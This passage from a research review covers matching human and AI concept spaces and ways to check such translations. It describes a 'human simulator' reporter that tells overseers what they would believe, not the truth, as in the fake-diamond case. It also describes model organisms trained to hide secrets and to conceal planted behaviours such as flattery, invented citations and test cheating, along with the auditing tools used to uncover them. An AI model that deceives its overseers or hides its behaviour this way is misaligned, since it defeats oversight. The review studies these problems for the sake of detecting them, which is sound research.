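| Guessing | No | 258 | 0.2% |
| Compressed scans with no rotation | No | 189 | 0.7% |
| Both people's scans mapped to a vision model's embeddings | No | 5.54 | 48% |
| Rotation between each pair of people | No | 2.70 | 78% |
| Rotations into the shared space | No | 2.11 | 82% |
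| Rotation fitted to paired photographs | Yes | 1.68 | 88% |
| Flexible linear map fitted to paired photographs | Yes | 1.64 | 89% |

The method performs almost as well as methods that use paired data, although those had at most 485 shared photographs to learn from and might improve with more.

A rotation can't stretch or bend one person's space to fit another's, so allowing only rotations tests whether people's embeddings share a geometry. The last two rows of the table suggest that they do, because a map that could stretch the space did hardly any better than a rotation. But the correlation between two people's tables of distances averaged only 0.63, so their embeddings can be similar enough to pick out a photograph while differing in many of the exact distances.

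Some of the similarity may also come from the method. Every person's encoder had the same design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues have not yet separated the effects of these choices from those of the brains. Shi and colleagues found that a training choice alone can produce a shared geometry in simple networks.

The results varied between people, with average ranks in the shared space from 1.04 for the best pair to 4.56 for the worst. Noisy scans probably don't explain all of this variation. The fifth participant's embeddings were consistent from one viewing to the next, with an average rank of 1.77, yet the first two participants' embeddings matched them relatively poorly, with ranks of 4.19 and 4.56. These brains may really differ more, or the method may have found worse rotations for them. With only eight people, the 95% interval for the overall average runs from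 about 1.3 to 2.9.

It's also unclear how much of the match involves concepts, because people can tell photographs apart by colour and layout as well as by what they show. With data from only the primary visual cortex, which mainly responds to simple features such as edges, a person's embedding from one viewing still picked out the same photograph from another viewing 54% of the time. This test compared viewings by the same person, not by different people, but it shows that identifying a photograph doesn't require a concept such as "dog".

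The team then tried to match four artificial networks to the same brain embeddings, this time with paired data. With maps as close to rotations as the different embedding sizes allowed, the best network had an average rank of 13.33. More flexible linear maps improved this to 5.86, still much worse than the 2.11 between people. This suggests the networks contain much of the same information as the brain but arrange it differently. The comparison somewhat favours the matches between people, because the brain embeddings came from encoders of the same design and the team tested only each network's final layer.

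### Do better models match brains better?

If the Platonic hypothesis extends to brains, more capable models should match brains better. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies with this prediction in mind. Of these studies, 22 used encoding models.

Studies generally support a match between brains and models, but several results conflict. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of a model's size. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a regression more predictors whether or not the model has learned anything. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brains almost as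 well as models trained on billions.

Training on several kinds of data had a more consistent effect. Models trained on both images and text usually matched brains better than models trained on only one, especially in regions that respond to meaning. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that language models match even the brain's high-level responses to images. The middle layers of language models tend to match brains better than the final layers, which specialise in predicting the next word.

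The review classified each study by whether its findings broadly agreed with each prediction, and the studies used different datasets and measures, so the review can't be used to estimate how large any of these effects is.

### What else could explain a high brain score?

In the most cited result in this area, Schrimpf and colleagues found that the language model GPT2-XL explained 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset of brain recordings. They took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting upcoming words. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the study's three datasets and traced much of the match to a flaw in how the study divided the data.

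In the main dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The original study had assigned sentences to training and testing at random, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both. Brain signals drift slowly, so responses recorded close together are similar whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used no information about language, only which sentences were close together in time. It predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better, and accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the main dataset.

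Holding out whole passages for testing reduced the baseline's score to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed well above the baseline's, and language models still did better than embeddings that give each word the same vector in every context. So the flaw accounted for only part of the measured match.

An earlier paper from the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), found that the length of a sentence and its position in the passage fully explained the surprisingly good scores of untrained models. Those two features and fixed word embeddings together explained most of the trained GPT2-XL's score in the main dataset, and word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoid these problems.

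Two reanalyses from 2026 applied stricter controls to other recordings, some of them made with electrodes in the brain. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required a model to pass four tests:

- It predicts brain responses better than simple features of the text and better than scrambled versions of its own features.
- Its matches with different parts of the brain follow the same pattern as matches between brains.
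- Removing a particular mechanism from the model's features harms the predictions that should depend on it.
- It approaches the level of agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 combined results passed. An artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data did pass, so the procedure can detect a match when one exists. But it may be too strict for some of the data. Real brains passed the second test when Jia compared repeated recordings in one dataset, but not when Jia compared different people in another.

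*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) tested only prediction on the same three main datasets. Of 432 comparisons, 67 survived the controls, all in two of the datasets. Averaged over participants, the gain over simple features was indistinguishable from zero in every dataset. Any real match in these recordings therefore seems local and small.

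*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found evidence that the matches are not just an effect of activations having many dimensions. The matches remained after researchers reduced the number of dimensions, and they appeared only for models trained on human language. These results rule out some explanations, but the matches could still come from word-level features that any model of human language would learn.

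RSA also has confounds. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on a road. A brain that classifies objects by shape and a network that uses only the background would produce similar tables of distances. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows in simulations that two systems can get high RSA scores while classifying objects in completely different ways. It recommends changing the images to break the link between objects and backgrounds, for example by putting the animals on roads.

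### Very different models with the same score

Even without confounds, a high score may not distinguish between models. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with the brain scans of people watching videos. A family of models trained to predict missing parts of videos scored best. But in many brain regions, a model trained to match pictures with captions and another trained to work out three-dimensional shape did about equally well. With linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every region.

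A further proposed test uses how well brain regions predict one another. A region in one person's brain predicts some regions in another person's brain well and others poorly, and this profile was very stable across people. A model layer that truly matches a region should have the same profile of scores, but even top-ranked models often didn't. Models with nearly equal scores for a region could have very different profiles.

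In their view, a high score may be enough for a model used to predict brain responses, but the claim that a model computes as the brain does needs stronger evidence. Model stitching provides such evidence for two networks, but researchers have no equivalent for people, because they can't copy a network's activations into someone's brain and see whether the person still recognises a dog.

### Adjusting a model to human judgements

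Another approach uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three photographs and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used this task to change how vision models arrange their concepts.

A model answers by comparing dot products between its embeddings. If S_ab is the dot product for pictures a and b, the probability that the model pairs them and rejects c is

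exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

If the dot products are 2 for a lizard and a fern, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern, the model pairs the lizard with the fern and leaves out the dog 67% of the time. One of the original models placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

The team had 4.7 million human judgements, but these covered only 1,854 objects, too narrow a range to retrain large models directly. They first fitted a linear adjustment to one model's embeddings so that its choices and its uncertainty resembled people's. The adjusted model agreed with people 61.7% of the time on new triplets, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. The team then used it to label ten million triplets from a much larger set of photographs, and fine-tuned other models on those labels.

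Accuracy improved most on judgements across broad categories, such as animals and plants, rising from 36–57% to 66–69%. This exceeds the 62% agreement between people, which is possible because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and a model may predict that more reliably than a typical individual does. The adjusted models also classified pictures better from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 tests.

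This shows that researchers can move a model's frame closer to people's without making it less useful. But it doesn't translate the original frame, and it supplies only relations between pictures. A model could make all the right choices and still represent "animal" in a way that fails on unusual cases.

The match may also hold only at certain levels of processing. *MAME*, a study in which people's responses guide changes to images, found that people and vision models agreed about high-level features but differed in low-level processing. This is unexpected because low-level features, such as edges, seemed the most likely to be common to any two visual systems.

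### Whose concepts?

A majority answer may hide large differences between people. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarities among ten animals or ten politicians. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

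People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. The reported reliability between people was only 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because two randomly chosen people will agree at least about half the time on a question with two options.

The study's main analysis, which is stronger evidence, sorted people into groups with similar answers, preferring fewer groups and allowing for inconsistency in each person's own answers. This produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for a given animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a given politician. People typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

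In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?" The numbers of groups were similar to those in the first experiment. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

These results don't show that people disagree about which animals are seals. One person may compare a penguin with a whale because both swim, and another may compare it with a chicken because both are birds, but they may still recognise the same animals as penguins. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity depends on which features a person compares, but argue that the differences still reveal something about the underlying concepts. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts.

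An average can also describe a frame that nobody has. If half of a group places penguins close to seals and the other half places them close to chickens, the average puts them in between. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, warns that averaged ratings hide individual and cultural differences, and that researchers have often assumed young adults' answers apply to everyone. Language may reduce the variation, since *Mind Melds* found that verbal labels bring people's representations closer together.

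For a question like "Is the diamond in the vault?", any of these frames would probably do. The choice matters more for words such as "harm" or "fair", and for unusual cases of ordinary words. Marti and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that people disagree more about atypical examples, such as objects halfway between a cup and a bowl. In such cases, a translator that targets a single human frame has to adopt some people's concepts over others'.

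### What could brain data add to alignment?

*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects findings that proponents take as a sign that networks already represent much of the world as brains do. If they are right, many human concepts should have fairly simple counterparts in a model, which would make a direct translator easier to find. The critics' results weaken this argument because a network can predict brain activity through sentence length or word identity without sharing the concepts that overseers care about.

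A more ambitious approach is to train models on brain recordings in the hope that they adopt human concepts. The results so far are mixed. López-Cardona and colleagues report that this training made speech models better match brain regions that process meaning and improved their performance on tasks involving meaning. The gains for multilingual text models were small and inconsistent. Meek and colleagues tried the approach with moral judgements, which are closer to what alignment researchers want. Training on neither brain scans nor examples of moral reasoning consistently improved the models' match with the brain or their performance.

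Brain recordings may be more useful for finding what a model lacks. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for parts of stories where a language model predicted brain responses badly. The two themes that stood out were social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on ordinary datasets about these themes improved its predictions. The study used only narrative texts, and better predictions don't establish that the model understands people's feelings as a reader does.

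Even perfect brain recordings would not solve the vault problem. If someone watches footage of a flawless fake, their brain will represent the diamond as still on its pedestal, so a reporter trained to match that brain state would be a human simulator.

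## How can a translation be checked when there is no answer key?

Without an answer key, researchers have to test a translation indirectly. Each test misses some wrong translations, so we can't interpret a pass without knowing which errors the test can detect.

### Held-out paired examples

If people can find out the truth in some cases, they can set a few of those cases aside and count the translation's errors on them. For example, the vault's owners could open it after randomly chosen plans and compare the reporter's answers with what they find. If they find no errors in 300 checks, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a reporter with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

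Random checks rarely catch rare errors. If a thief leaves a perfect fake in one case out of 100,000, a human simulator has a 99.7% chance of passing 300 random checks. A probe for "collar" would also pass as a probe for "dog" if the held-out photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Someone has to think of the difference that matters and choose held-out cases that differ from the training cases in that way.

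### Round trips

A round-trip test needs no labels at all. Suppose F translates from a model's frame into a person's and G translates back, so that G(F(x)) = x for every state x. Let P be any invertible rearrangement of the person's concepts. Now replace F with "F then P", and G with "P⁻¹ then G". The new round trip is

G(P⁻¹(P(F(x)))) = G(F(x)) = x,

so the new pair passes whenever the old one does. In this example, P swaps "dog" and "car".

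| Model's state | Correct translation (F) | Wrong translation (F then P) | After P⁻¹ | After G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | dog | car | dog | s₁ |
| s₂ | wolf | wolf | wolf | s₂ |
| s₃ | car | dog | car | s₃ |

All six ways of arranging three labels pass. With ten labels, there are more than 3.6 million.

Round trips became popular through CycleGAN, a method for translating between two collections of images without paired data. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced it, added the round trip to another requirement, that the translated images as a whole look like the target collection. That requirement was not enough on its own, because a powerful enough network could meet it by matching the images at random.

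Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, worked out what the two requirements together leave undetermined. A perfect solution stays perfect after any rearrangement that leaves the frequencies of everything in the data unchanged, and any two perfect solutions differ by exactly such a rearrangement. If 50% of the photographs show dogs, 30% wolves and 20% cars, swapping any of these categories would change the frequencies, so the requirements rule it out. If dogs and cars are equally common, a translation can swap them and still meet both requirements. They also showed that smooth rearrangements of this kind exist under mild conditions, and that a network translating a collection of images into itself can learn one instead of leaving each image unchanged.

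Requiring a translation to preserve distances excludes more rearrangements. Suppose that in both frames, "dog" is 1 away from "wolf", and "car" is 5 away from each of them. Swapping "dog" and "car" then fails, because s₁ and s₂ are 1 apart but their translations, "car" and "wolf", are 5 apart. But swapping "dog" and "wolf" leaves all three distances the same, so it passes. If all three concepts were equally far apart, every rearrangement would pass. The requirement excludes only those P that change some distance, so it can't exclude a symmetry of the data.

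One known pair, such as s₁ and "dog", would be enough to rule out the swap with "wolf". *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to images, where methods that only match distributions can turn a 7 into a different digit. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) instead requires one translation to match several subsets of the data at once. Dogs and wolves may be equally common overall, but dogs are more common in city photographs, so the swap would fail there. This method still requires knowing which subset in one frame corresponds to which in the other.

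Ambiguity in theory doesn't always cause errors in practice. *AlignFlow* (2019) proves that one of its training objectives can't identify the right translation for certain symmetrical data, but reports much better results with two other objectives.

A translator can also pass a round-trip test by hiding a copy of the input in its output. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found that the network hid details of the source image in a nearly invisible pattern, then used them to restore the original. Blurring the translated image should expose the hidden copy, and paraphrasing can similarly expose a code in a written description. Neither method would detect a translator that consistently swaps concepts.

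### Interventions and changed situations

Intervening on a network's activations can show whether it uses a concept, which round trips can't. But an edit can produce the expected behaviour for another reason. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) added an "honesty" direction to the activations of models with hidden bad habits. The models often confessed to bad habits they didn't have, so a confession was not proof that the direction had revealed the truth.

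Researchers can also change the situation instead of the network, as when they rewrote safety tests to look more realistic and counted how often an autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a test. Removing the diamond in plain view does not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both will change their answer to "no". To tell them apart, researchers have to change only the fact or only the evidence.

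| Change | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the diamond for a perfect fake | Changes to "no" | Still answers "yes" |
| Leave the diamond but show the camera an empty pedestal | Still answers "yes" | Changes to "no" |

This is a strong test for any trick researchers can set up themselves, but a reporter that simulates a person who knows all those tricks would still pass.

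### Agreement and comparison with other networks

Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If their errors have the same cause, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. A probe and an activation oracle will probably both report a diamond if both learned from the answers of people who were fooled by the fake, however different the two methods may seem.

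A comparison with a random network reveals when a map supplies the answer itself, as did the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models. But it can't show whether a map has found "dog" or "collar", because a trained network may represent both.

A more specific comparison uses the same network before it learned the fact being tested. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, then gave an auditor information from their activations, which helped the auditor guess the secrets. The same kind of information from the original model generally didn't help, so the benefit came from what the models had learned. The exception was a secret instruction in a code that the original model could already partly read.

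### Do descriptions of activations add anything to the text?

A verbaliser might recover the input text from an activation and then answer from its own knowledge instead of the target model's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

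The researchers studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a prompt for a model that has no special training. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) fine-tunes a verbaliser to answer questions about the activations from a whole text. The questions, such as which currency a country uses, came from six standard sets. For comparison, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question but no activations.

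| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

So a verbaliser could do well on these questions without learning anything about the target beyond its input. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstructed text also averaged 64%, so the activations contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to answer from the text alone.

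To test for privileged information directly, the researchers taught the target facts that the verbaliser didn't know. They invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. After the shuffle, the verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When the researchers made up the attributes, such as a country that doesn't exist, both methods scored zero on all six, although the target had learned them.

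They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Patchscopes also gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. LIT gives only one answer, so the scores at the top of its range are harder to attribute to luck.

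These results are a serious problem for the two methods, at least in models with 8 billion parameters, but they don't show that every verbaliser fails. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles had some success on a similar test with fictional people, so they did recover some knowledge specific to the target. As a control that would suit any such method, Li and colleagues suggest choosing questions that the target and the verbaliser answer differently when given the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the activations, it is probably reading them.

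### Planted secrets and behaviours

Researchers have an answer key for at least one fact about a model organism. Cywiński and colleagues made three kinds of model organism. One plays Taboo with a secret word, one follows a coded instruction, and one answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model acts as the auditor.

On direct questions about the secret, the best methods used only the models' text. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, and another was to have the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse on the secret word. Interpretability tools helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without activating its internal representation of the secret.

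The study also shows how easily a planted secret can make a method look better than it is. In an earlier version, the researchers trained two of the three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made interpretability tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated examples.

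*AuditBench* is larger, with 56 models and 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on either invented documents about the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

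| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies that the auditor has started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The agent benefited from these methods only when it had the helper model. When it had to write its own openings for raw text, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs. It also missed good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoder features pointed to programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

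How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training.

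This spread makes it hard to predict how well a tool would find something that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones with more diffuse problems. Cywiński and colleagues raise the same doubt about secrets that come from a single round of fine-tuning. But a habit that a model wasn't trained to conceal could be easier to find. Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, which led researchers to faulty training data, were not planted, but people could already see them in its output.

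Success rates on planted behaviours also don't measure false alarms. Suppose a tool finds a hidden behaviour in 58% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 30% of those that don't. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, only about 18% of the tool's reports will be right. To estimate the false alarm rate, researchers need to run the same audit on models in which they have planted nothing, but even those models may have hidden behaviours that nobody planted.

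### Translating animals

People who want to translate animal communication have no paired data and can't plant a message whose meaning they know. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) asks when translation is possible anyway. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, several of whom work with the sperm whale research project CETI, define a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. They choose the translator whose English output a language model scores as most plausible.

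In their simplest example, which uses Welsh in place of whale, the pattern of who eats whom identifies the words. Suppose we know the English sentences "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it must mean "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it means "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, and salmon eat herring, so "eog" means "salmon" and "bennog" means "herring".

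For random networks of this kind, they prove that with 99% probability the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n / m),

where n is the number of things the English network contains, r is the number in the animals' network, d is the average number of links per thing, α measures from 0 to 1 how far the two networks agree, and m is the number of recorded messages. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first, which comes from parts of the network that look alike. The first term falls as d rises, so richer languages are easier to translate. If α halves, d has to quadruple to keep this term the same. The bound ignores computing time, and finding the best translator may be impractical.

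The same reasoning explains why a consistent error is usually hard to sustain. If a translator always turns "reef" into "ocean basin", it produces "At the basin, there were a lot of sea turtles", to which a language model assigns a low probability, presumably because turtles don't live there. To keep the error plausible, the translator would have to change "turtles" too, and then whatever the whales communicate about turtles. A wrong translation goes undetected only if its substitutions fit everything the language model has learned, which makes it a symmetry like the swap of "dog" and "wolf". Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that two beings could in principle talk through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural. Choosing the most plausible translation is also a form of charity, so it carries the same risk when the speaker knows more than the listener.

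*On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to score a translator without interacting with the animals. The translator translates each part of an exchange separately. A language model then compares the translations in their original order with a shuffled version and picks the more coherent order. A translator that produces fluent text unrelated to its input should score about 50%, because its sentences will make no more sense in one order than another.

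They tested this on languages for which reference translations exist. Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available text, such as Tulu and Yakut. The correlation between the shuffle score and a score based on the English version was 0.54 for single articles, 0.96 for scores averaged by translator, and 0.86 for scores averaged by language. On ten artificial languages designed to be unlike human ones, the correlation was 0.78 for the translator averages and 0.94 for the language averages. The method is therefore good at ranking translators but much less reliable for judging any one translation.

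The test can also underrate a good translator or overrate a bad one. If cows only ever exchange "I'm here" and "Where are you?", a perfect translator would score about 50%, since the order hardly matters. If every message began with its number in the sequence, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers. A reader would notice that error at once, but would probably miss a consistent swap of two similar animals.

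Biologists can intervene by playing recorded calls back to animals, but this is expensive and can disturb them. Paradise and colleagues calculate that if observing a message costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, passive observation can come within about 0.05 of the interactive method's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a quarter of the cost. Their list of cases where interaction may still be needed includes fine distinctions, unfamiliar situations and questions about what would have happened otherwise, and the fake diamond involves all three.

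### Combining the tests

Tests are most useful in combination when each catches errors that the others miss.

| Wrong translation | Tests it can pass | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| "Collar" in place of "dog" | Held-out photographs from the same collection; comparison with a random network | Photographs of dogs without collars |
| A consistent swap of two concepts | Round trips, and distance checks if the data are symmetrical | One reliable pair, or a change that affects only one of the concepts |
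| A map that supplies the answer itself | Interventions, if the map is flexible enough | Comparison with a random network |
| A concept that the network represents but doesn't use | Held-out pairs | Interventions |
| A verbaliser that relies on its own knowledge | Questions about familiar facts | Facts that only the target has learned |
| A human simulator | Every check based on what people believe | A deception that researchers set up themselves |

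For example, an auditor could fit a linear probe on varied photographs to see whether it tracks the concept across all of them, and confirm that it fails on a random network, which would suggest that the result depends on training. The auditor could then edit the direction the probe finds to see whether behaviour changes as expected, and repeat the check on a model organism, where the correct answer is known. A wrong translation would have to pass four different tests, so together they provide much more evidence than one test run four times.

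No combination of these tests covers a fact that people have no way to check. Suppose a direct translator and a human simulator agree on every case that people can verify, including all the deceptions they can stage. Held-out pairs and planted facts can't distinguish the two, because those tests require someone to know the truth. Structural tests can't either, because the predictor may represent "a person would think the diamond is there" as stably as "the diamond is there", and use it just as much.

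Interventions can help if the fact has consequences that people understand. Editing "the diamond is there" should change the predictor's forecast of what a jeweller will find next month, while editing "a person watching would think so" should change its forecast of what the guards will do tonight. But if the fake diamond would fool every jeweller and instrument, the two edits could lead to the same forecasts about everything people will ever observe. Choosing between the reporters would then depend on an assumption about how training generalises from cases people can check to those they can't.
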